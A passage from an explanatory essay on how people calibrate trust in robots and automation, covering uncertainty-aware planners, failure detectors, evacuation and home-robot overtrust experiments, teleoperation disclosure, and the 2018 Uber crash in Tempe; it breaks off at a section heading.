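Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will complete at least the chosen proportion of new tasks, but the proof depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the new scenarios and the calibration data are independent draws from the same distribution. A robot calibrated on an office kitchen therefore has no guarantee in a family home, where people use different objects and phrase their requests differently. Labelling 400 new examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones, which is feasible for a company but a lot to ask of every household.

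The proof also assumes that the model has an accurate description of the objects, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption failed fairly often with a real robot in an office kitchen. The target was 85%, and 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. If a person misunderstood one question in twenty and the robot asked in 67% of scenarios, about another 3% of tasks would fail.

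In a test of KnowNo with a robot arm that sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without help, it would have completed only 38%. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so its user would have had to stay nearby. A simpler rule with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72% of the steps and at least once in every trial.

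The guarantee is an average over all tasks, including those in which a person helped, so users can't infer from it that the robot is right whenever it doesn't ask. In the office kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan had occurred when the robot didn't ask, almost 40% of the actions it took without asking would have been wrong. The real figure may be much lower, since a plan also counts as wrong if the robot asks but doesn't offer the correct option. To decide whether to check the robot's work when it hasn't asked, a user would need its success rate in those cases.

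### Alarms for robots that plan in movements

KnowNo can compare options because its language model plans in words. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements directly. These models don't produce a list of options to count, so engineers have to look for signs of trouble in the movements or inside the neural network.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from a model's internal features during successful and failed attempts. It produces a single number for the likelihood of failure, so that the robot can stop, back up or ask for help. The researchers tested it on tasks it had not seen in training, since these models often fail at new tasks. They report that the internal features show similar signs of success and failure across tasks.

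Another method compares successive predictions. π0, one of the models tested in *FailureSpot* (2026), predicts 50 actions, carries out five and then predicts again. The last 45 actions of the old prediction overlap with the new one, and a large disagreement between them may mean something is wrong. This doesn't work for OpenVLA, which predicts only one action at a time. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. This can catch failures that one detector would miss, but it can add false alarms. If each detector alone went off in 5% of successful runs, together they could go off in up to 10%.

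These systems also use conformal prediction to set their thresholds, but the guarantee it provides can be different here. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold using scores from successful runs and lets it vary over the course of the task, because the scores rise and fall even when the robot is succeeding. This threshold limits how often the alarm sounds during a successful run, but it doesn't determine how many failures the alarm will catch, which researchers have to measure separately. The successful runs come from familiar tasks, so there may be more false alarms on new ones.

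Researchers judge these detectors mainly by how accurately and how early they detect failures. Someone standing beside the robot would also want to know what has gone wrong, which a single score doesn't show. However, a detector could prompt the robot to ask a question or make a motion like Kwon's, which requires the robot to recognize that it is stuck.

### Saying it aloud

A robot that can talk could state its limits. Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that people need information about a robot's capabilities before their trust in it can be justified. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* tested when to provide this information. In a restaurant setting, 120 people each had three spoken conversations with a social robot, which described its capabilities proactively, only in reaction to a problem, or not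 at all. People preferred the proactive robot and spoke to it more conversationally. This is evidence about how to start a conversation, but people can speak more naturally to a robot without having a better idea of what it will get wrong.

Whether a spoken warning improves reliance depends on its content. Suppose the dishwasher robot that mostly breaks wine glasses says "I sometimes break things". An owner who never checked may start to check every load. If it says "I often break wine glasses", she can check only the loads with wine glasses, which saves about 40 minutes over 100 evenings compared with checking them all. If the robot instead succeeds with 98% of loads of every kind, checking every load is more trouble than the breakages would be, so the vague warning could make her reliance worse.

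Jelínek and Fischer have studied several ways to regulate trust, including transparency about the robot. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), they compared five such strategies in an experiment with a social robot. The University of Southern Denmark lists a later paper, *The Content of Transparency Matters* (2025), which evaluates what robots say about their capabilities. Their 2026 conference paper works towards a model of how such statements affect how people calibrate their trust.

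Disclosing a limit or a mistake can raise trust. Trust ratings rose in Kwon's study, and in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who built LEGO cars with help from a chat assistant trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes. But higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. Of the experiments described here, Huang's driving study comes closest to testing reliance, because the same people judged a better and a worse policy. A similar test of spoken warnings would give people one robot that often breaks wine glasses and another that rarely does, then record which loads they check.

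## An evacuation robot that people followed after it had failed

Seeing a robot fail teaches people something about its limits without any display or warning, and they should then rely on it less for similar tasks. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether people do this in an apparent fire, using a robot that had just guided the participants through a building.

The researchers were interested in robot guides because people tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, even when another exit is nearer. This can cause deadly crowding at one door. A robot could send some of them another way, but only if they followed it.

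### The meeting room and the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* with 26 people, who did not know that it would involve an emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each participant followed a brightly coloured robot that had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher. The robot led 13 people straight to a meeting room. With the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

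The participant then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in view with red lights on, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed its directions instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

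The researchers had expected participants who had seen the robot get lost to ignore it. However, following it wasn't obviously a mistake. The robot was pointing to an exit, and the smoke was in the hallway that participants had come in by, so some might have gone the other way even without a robot. The experiment had no group without one, so we can't tell how many would have.

It also can't show that the robot's failure had no effect. If the failure had cut the share of people who follow to 85%, there would still be a 12% chance that all 13 would follow. Reliably detecting a drop from 95% to 80% would have required about 75 people in each group.

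### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers tried worse failures on another 16 people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists a broken robot, an immobilized robot (five people) and incorrect guidance (six people), so the other five must have had the broken robot. For several participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

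Of the 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit, according to Robinette's count in Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, so the 16 in the follow-ups must have been the other 11 who followed, the 2 who waited and the 3 who left.

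Most of the six people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. This is the strongest evidence of overtrust in the study because the robot's directions were visibly bad when people had to decide. But six people are too few for a useful estimate of how often this would happen. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. They may have paid more attention to what it was doing at the time than to how it had performed earlier.

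Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, report that several participants said they followed the robot partly because its sign lit up during the evacuation, which made it seem more legitimate. According to Wagner's slides, participants also said they trusted the robot, and few had noticed the exit sign. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, so many may not have thought they were in danger.

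### Failures in simulated evacuations

The same group had found a very different result online. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze that looked like an office. Participants chose before each of two rounds whether to use a guide robot. In the first round, the robot either led them straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner far from it.

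In one version, participants had a minute to get out and were told to act as they would in a real emergency. About 70% chose to use the robot in the first round. Many of those who refused didn't want to trust a machine with their lives. Of the 60 people who used the robot and saw it fail, 31 used it again, compared with 29 of the 30 who saw it succeed. It made little difference whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place.

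Of the 31 people who used the failed robot again, 13 said they were curious, 8 thought it was better than finding the way alone and 6 expected it to do better next time. Choosing the robot therefore didn't always mean trusting it. In another version of the experiment, which offered a cash bonus for getting out quickly, 42 of 60 people used the robot again after it failed, but only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it.

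The maze also differs from the real building in the task the robot failed. In the maze, the robot failed to find an exit, which was the same job it would have in the next round. In the building, it had failed on an ordinary walk to a meeting room, where getting lost only delayed the participant a little. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner ran an online experiment that was closer to the physical one. A robot led people to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to lead them to an exit they couldn't see. For some participants, a crowd of virtual people ran the other way.

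| Experiment | Used or followed the robot after good guidance | Used or followed it after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Online maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Online maze, simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Online office, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Online office, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

With about 60 people in each condition of the online office, chance could explain the drop from 75% to 60% without a crowd. The robot's mistake mattered much more when participants could follow other people instead. In the real building, each participant saw only the robot, so the experiment may have missed an effect of failure that would appear in a crowded corridor.

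Even so, the results from the building and the online office are hard to reconcile. If 60% of people would follow a robot after seeing it get lost, the chance that all 13 would do so is about 0.1%. Some difference between the two settings or the people in them must have affected the results.

### Why people might behave differently in a real building

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests, as one explanation, that danger makes people more willing to depend on a robot, and adds that they may shift responsibility for the decision to it. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and pliable, so researchers need physical experiments to check what they find in simulations. However, the low realism scores weaken any explanation that depends on participants feeling endangered.

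The robot's physical presence could also matter. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) cites an experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. Walking past a robot that is pointing may be harder than declining its help on a screen.

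People in the real building may also have had less time to think about other exits than those in an early simulation. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 students each evacuate a simulated shopping mall seven times, six of those times with a robot. Everyone followed it at least twice, but only five did so every time. Four said they lost trust in it when it passed a clearly marked exit to lead them to a more distant one. Six said they followed it until they knew the building better, then took the route that seemed fastest. Participants in the real building evacuated only once, and few noticed the exit sign.

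The participants differed too. Those in the building were mostly college students who had come to a university for a study, while those in the maze and the online office were paid workers at their own computers. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences explains the results.

### Trust, obedience, haste or the sign

The main experiment varied only how well the robot guided people to the meeting room. It can test whether a recent failure makes people less likely to follow the robot, but it can't show why everyone followed it.

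The participants may have trusted the robot, as they said. But they answered after following it, and people sometimes explain a decision with a belief they didn't have when they made it. Wagner and colleagues also point out that following a robot isn't evidence of trust if the person sees no alternative. Participants knew the way they had come in, but some may not have thought of using it.

The participants may instead have been obeying the researchers, who had asked them to follow the robot earlier. The robot was still there when the alarm went off, and it may have seemed to have the university's approval. In his blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how much authority the robot had compared with a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. One reader suggested that the robot had stood in for the person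 who told participants to follow it.

The low realism scores support this explanation, because someone who suspects the fire is part of the study has good reason to keep doing what the study seems to require. Some people followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because they may have assumed someone had fixed it.

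Time pressure alone is unlikely to explain why people followed the robot after it had failed. The simulated emergency had a 60-second countdown, yet nearly half of those who had seen the robot fail chose not to use it. The belief that an emergency robot must know more than the people it guides is also unlikely to be enough by itself, because the simulated robot had emergency signs and waving arms too. Either factor could still matter in combination with real smoke or a robot a few steps away.

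To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test each one separately. They could remove the sign from the robot, replace the robot with a person or a fixed arrow, or run the experiment in a building unconnected to the researchers. They would also need a group with no guide.

### A robot at a dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment, so obedience to an experimenter is unlikely to explain what they did. The researchers placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, and a hidden operator had it ask people to let it in or out. The doors had signs instructing residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

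In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for "Robot Grub", a company the researchers had invented.

| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Let the delivery robot in | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The delivery disguise raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. Many people who saw the plain robot said they didn't know what it was for, while almost everyone who saw the disguised one thought it was delivering cookies. An obvious purpose made people more willing to do what the robot asked, which suggests that the sign on the evacuation robot mattered too. The disguise combined the company's name, a box of cookies and a spoken explanation, so the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people.

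Groups were much more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by the others and kept their doubts to themselves. One group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card and let it in even though it only repeated its request.

In 15 trials, someone said the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it. The difference from the other trials was not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that fear of a bomb made people more helpful. The interviews may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers describe asking people who had helped about their concerns and asking the others why they had refused, so those who had helped may have been more likely to mention a bomb.

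Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but people had other reasons to open the door. One woman let the robot in so she could share a video of it. The dormitory experiment also didn't compare the robot with a person asking to come in. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people may be careless about secure doors whether or not a robot is involved. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people will give an unknown robot access to a building without checking who sent it.

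### Later evacuation studies

In 2021, Wagner knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot with human evacuees. About 12% of people followed that group's robot. The two studies differed too much to compare directly, but this result is a reason not to expect everyone to follow a robot in every building.

Wagner's group has since run more physical experiments. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people during robot-guided evacuations and used the videos to build a model that predicts where an evacuee will move next. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes trials in which a smoke alarm goes off without warning while the participant is reading. The researchers were comparing a robot that leads people all the way to an exit with robots that stand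 at junctions and direct people from one to the next. They also report that in simulation most people followed a crowd instead of the robot.

Explanations can also make people more likely to follow a robot. In a simulated evacuation, a crowd headed one way while a robot directed people another, and more people followed the robot if it explained its directions (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020). A well-timed apology can have a similar effect. Neither an explanation nor an apology makes the robot better at finding an exit, so a designer who adds one to help people evacuate could increase overtrust.

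*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that addresses some gaps in the original study. Participants first explore a building freely, and the robot tells them that they can leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then gives some participants bad advice, eventually trying to lead them towards a distant exit near the shooter. It switches itself off for others, to show what people do without guidance. If people still follow the robot past nearby exits, it will be harder to argue that they thought they had to.

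## How appearance and faults affect trust in home robots

A home robot's requests are rarely as urgent as an evacuation robot's, so a person who finds a request odd can stop to think or phone the owner. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied whether people would still do what a home robot asked after seeing it make mistakes.

### Orange juice in a plant pot

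Forty people took part, one at a time, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. In the scenario, each had come to make lunch with a friend but found only the friend's robot at home. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected. For the others, it sometimes drove in the wrong direction or did something else. The robot then asked everyone to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them.

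Participants who had seen the robot's faults rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice.

The experiment was too small to show that the faults made no difference to compliance. If each group had 20 people and the same share of both poured the juice, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 29 percentage points either side of zero. A rating scale also picks up smaller changes than a yes-or-no choice, which may partly explain why only the ratings fell. The fall in ratings may also depend on the setting. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) found that a robot's faulty instructions in a manufacturing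 task had no significant effect on how participants saw it.

Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply did depend on the type of request, for example on whether its effects could be undone, which isn't possible after looking at someone's private files. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to phone the friend and 1 minute to get the letters back out of the bin. Throwing them away without phoning then takes less time even if the robot is certainly wrong, so a participant who did it needn't have trusted the robot much. If the juice kills a plant that takes an hour to replace, phoning first saves time on average unless the robot is right more than 96.7% of the time.

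### Why people did as the robot asked

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into three overlapping categories. Twenty-six people said they had simply followed instructions, 8 referred to being in an experiment, and 6 expressed regret. The researchers didn't ask directly whether the experiment had influenced people, so it may have influenced more than 8. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. Others mentioned Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. As with the evacuation robot, trust in the machine is hard to separate from obedience to the people running the study.

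Washburn and colleagues suspected that volunteering for a study makes people more likely to agree to later requests. They recruited students in a university library to follow a delivery robot, which led some of them to a door marked as an alarmed emergency exit. Nobody opened it. However, the robot only beeped, and participants weren't sure what the beeps meant, so this doesn't show that they would have refused a clear request. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning.

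People may also defer to a robot because they doubt human memory. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many would have followed it even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. The researchers interpret this as overtrust and found it whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency. But people forget whether they have taken a pill, and a robot that keeps a log could well be right more often than they are. To establish overtrust, we would need to know how often the robot and the person are each wrong.

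### An expressive robot that gives bad advice

The faulty robot in Salem's experiment steered badly and made mistakes in carrying out selections, but its requests depended on what the friend who owned it wanted. A participant could reasonably think that a robot that steered badly still knew its owner's wishes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested a fault more closely connected to their measure of trust. Their robot gave bad advice, and they measured whether people took it.

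Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports a study in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator ran from a script. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" as it listened. For the others, it said the same things but stayed still.

Each man had three sessions with the robot. Each session began with four minutes of small talk. He then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one he hadn't chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his ranking. The robot made no errors in the first two sessions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted him and asked him to repeat himself.

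Reported trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and the robot's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. Well-calibrated trust would change in roughly this way, since the robot's advice had become worse.

The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in social bonding, and tracked oxygen levels in the brain with a sensor on the forehead. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps people notice broken expectations and another that helps them work out what someone else intends. Men with higher oxytocin during these errors trusted the robot less and took its advice less often, so the researchers think the hormone was acting as a warning signal, not a sign of bonding. They did not see this pattern with the still robot. These findings are exploratory correlations, with saliva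 samples taken at only three points, so they can't show that oxytocin caused the distrust.

Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel reports that trust fell sharply for both versions and that the loss affected behaviour more clearly with the expressive one. Four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss worse.

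The errors came last in every session plan, so boredom or tiredness may explain part of the fall. Further analyses that allowed for a different order gave only weak support for the oxytocin result. All the participants were young men, and they met only one robot design. Ayaz owns a small share in a company that makes the brain sensors.

None of the errors could injure anyone, and nobody loses anything by reordering five paintings. The study therefore can't show whether a charming robot would lose more trust than a plain one after dropping a pan, or whether its owner would then stand further away or stop letting it carry hot drinks.

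Other research also suggests that social skills don't make up for serious mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that was kind and used touch, but trusted it significantly less after it made an error with medication. But less serious mistakes can make a robot more likeable. According to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Mirnig and colleagues found that people preferred a robot that made mistakes to a flawless one, though the mistakes in such studies mattered little to the participants.

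The subtitle of *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) points the other way: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". Participants solved puzzles after hearing a robot's recommended answers. The researcher warned them that the robot might make mistakes, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. A robot's manner may matter more when people can't tell how well it is doing.

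### Trust before the robot has done anything

Buyers form an opinion of a home robot before they have seen it work. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that people quickly infer a robot's abilities and role from its appearance. Fiction has taught them to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness, and an armoured human shape with competence. Some makers promote home robots with expressive faces, soft fabrics and carefully chosen demonstration videos. Pagliarani and colleagues call the resulting trust "borrowed, not earned" and argue that it leads to greater disappointment when the robot fails.

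A soft appearance can also mislead people about physical safety. A padded arm can still hit someone hard if it moves fast, and a gentle face doesn't mean the robot will notice a child behind it. Underestimating a robot leaves useful abilities unused, but Pagliarani and colleagues consider overestimating it more dangerous because it can lead to contact the person didn't expect.

They overstate one part of the argument when they write that two decades of meta-analyses show trust attaching more and more to attributes such as form and personality "rather than to measured performance". The correlation between attributes and trust rose in the 2021 update by Hancock's group, but performance still had the stronger correlation. They also cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased trust in robots. The participants had seen the gripper work, so their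 trust had some basis besides its appearance.

*Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, cites research by Chanseau and colleagues on how critical people consider a robot's tasks to be. People's judgments often depended more on the type of task and how safe they felt than on what the robot looked like.

### The case for a friendly robot

Pagliarani and colleagues accept that people may never find out what an intimidating robot can do. People who expect little of a robot avoid it, so they don't discover its abilities and their expectations stay low. This kind of undertrust could be common among people who are nervous about robots. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, an experiment with the robot Pepper, Fallahi and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about interacting with robots beforehand felt more discomfort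 with Pepper afterwards (a correlation of 0.46). An approachable robot might help them, although the experiment didn't test that.

Friendly features can also be informative. A robot that turns its eyes towards a cup before reaching for it gives people an early clue about its goal. A soft body can make a collision less severe, so a soft appearance is sometimes accurate. Appearance becomes a problem when it suggests abilities the robot lacks. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend matching a robot's appearance and manner to its real role and capability. They cite evidence that people are less disappointed in a robot, and think better of it, when their expectations are modest than when it has been oversold.

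### Showing buyers the limits

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that owners begin with a structured first session in which they experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. For example, the robot could carry a mug, then try and fail to lift a full kettle. The session would have to include such failures, because Huang's Pong experiment suggests that owners would learn very little if the kettle were left out. A company may be reluctant to open with failures, because it has a commercial interest in making the robot seem capable.

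Their second proposal is to standardize the signals robots use to show what they can and cannot do, much like traffic signals. Each manufacturer now invents its own. With a common set, someone who had learned to recognize "I can't lift this" from one robot would recognize it from another, even as a guest in a home with an unfamiliar model. The signals would need testing with people who hadn't learned them, since even apparently simple lights on cars confused some pedestrians.

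The third is to ask users to estimate the robot's success rate, how far it can sense or how much contact it can tolerate, then subtract the measured value from their estimate. Suppose a robot hands over cups successfully 70% of the time. If one owner estimates 90% and another 50%, their errors of +20 and −20 points average to zero, even though both are wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want overestimates and underestimates reported separately, along with how often people intervene or needlessly avoid the robot.

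This would measure calibration much more directly than the ratings in Salem's or Topoglu's experiments, but only if the robot's success rate is measured in a setting like the owner's home. A rate measured in the manufacturer's test kitchen could be too high for a small flat with a dog. Pagliarani and colleagues present their remedies as a research agenda, so the effect of these remedies on owners still needs testing.

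### When a person is operating the robot

A robot's successes are weaker evidence of its own ability if a person sometimes controls it. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it said its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it didn't know.

Remote operators can help a home robot finish its chores, but their help can distort the owner's estimate of how well the robot works alone. Suppose a robot loads the dishwasher correctly 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a remote operator. If the operator handles half the loads, the owner sees an overall success rate of 77.5%. She will then expect too much of the robot when no operator is available. If the robot shows her each time who is in control, she can estimate the two rates separately. A general statement in the terms of sale that staff may sometimes take over wouldn't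 let her do this. Promotional videos filmed under remote control have the same problem, because they show what the robot's hands can do but not what its software can.

Fallahi and colleagues tested whether knowing that a person is operating a robot changes how people respond to it. They told 16 people that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it, which was true for both groups. The second group also saw the control room, and the operator came to check the robot before each task. Participants were looking after a friend's home and cat. The robot asked to see their identity documents, asked them to give the cat food and water, and invited them to play Sudoku and dance. If they showed it a bottle of clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution", it approved the liquid for the cat's bowl.

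| What participants did | Told it was autonomous | Told a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Showed an identity document | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 13 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| Played Sudoku | 14 of 16 | 15 of 17 |
| Asked for help with the Sudoku | 10 of 16 | 13 of 17 |
| Joined the dance | 7 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed fairly large effects. Sincerity was the only rating that differed significantly, averaging 6.36 for the supposedly autonomous robot and 5.16 for the other. Even this is weak evidence, because the researchers compared seven ratings, and if these were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck. The repeated checks could also have made the robot seem less sincere.

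Disclosure may still matter in a real home. Participants were in a university's house and saw that the operator was a researcher. An owner might feel very differently about a stranger watching her kitchen through the robot's cameras. She may want to decide when an operator can connect and which rooms they can see, whether or not this affects her trust in the robot's skill.

Visitors usually haven't agreed to anything, and they may not be able to tell who is controlling the robot. A person drove the library robot throughout Washburn's study. Participants who heard it make only sounds rated their agreement that it was remotely controlled at 3.41 out of 5 on average, while those who heard it speak gave 2.25. The comparison involved only 25 questionnaires and was not significant at the usual 5% level, but it suggests that people could be less likely to notice the operator of a more engaging robot.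 A coloured light would help visitors who knew what the colours meant. A spoken notice when someone takes over would be clearer, especially if the robot repeated it when a new person came into the room.

### Months and years at home

Salem's participants met the robot once, and Topoglu's spent an afternoon with it at most. More than 50 million Roombas have operated in private homes, but a robot vacuum requires much less trust than a humanoid that handles knives or medicine. Pagliarani and colleagues note that novelty effects fade over weeks. They say it is largely untested whether today's friendly designs will stay appealing through the first year of ownership. They worry most about owners becoming overconfident after many uneventful handovers, which a single-session experiment can't detect.

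Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. Their example is a faulty robot that repeatedly reminds a person with dementia to take the same dose of medicine. After 730 days without a fault, the owner could be 95% confident that the robot failed on fewer than about 0.4% of days. That might be good enough for loading the dishwasher. But if checking the medicine takes a minute and an overdose would mean a week in hospital, skipping the check saves time only if the robot fails on fewer than 0.01% of days. The owner would need about 83 years without a fault to be equally confident of that, and a software update could suddenly change the failure rate.

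## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Partial driving automation, which SAE calls Level 2, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever the system makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. The driver may have only a second or two to check the system's work, while the owner of a home robot can usually take a minute.

A Level 3 system such as Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT doesn't need this constant supervision, and a robotaxi needs no driver at all. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Waymo was running fully driverless taxis in 10 cities by February 2026. A driverless car that is still in development usually has a test operator on board, whose job is much the same as a Level 2 driver's. Neither the operator nor the driver can count on a warning, because the system may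 not detect its own mistake.

### Why supervision gets worse as the system improves

A partly automated car crashes when the system makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it. Suppose an early version makes such a mistake every 100 miles. The driver expects trouble and misses only 1 mistake in 1,000, so she crashes once every 100,000 miles on average. A later version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for most drivers. If she now misses 1 in 5, she crashes every 50,000 miles on average, which is twice as often as before even though the system is 100 times more reliable.

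If the system improves again, to one mistake every million miles, the driver will be far safer than she was at the start, even if she never watches the road. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is good enough for drivers to stop watching but still makes too many mistakes to be safe unsupervised.

These figures are invented, but studies of industrial monitoring and air traffic control support the assumption that people miss more failures when failures are rare. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviews this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Drivers also become more willing to look away with experience, because nearly every glance at a phone ends without harm.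 At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres during a five-second glance.

### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB wrote that report about a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat.

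The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The system's label for her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The system predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It again predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
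| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | The prediction changed with the label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and the system held back its braking for one second |
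| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator took the wheel |

Whenever the system changed its label for the woman, it ignored the positions it had already recorded and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, which it never did for her.

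### The disabled brakes

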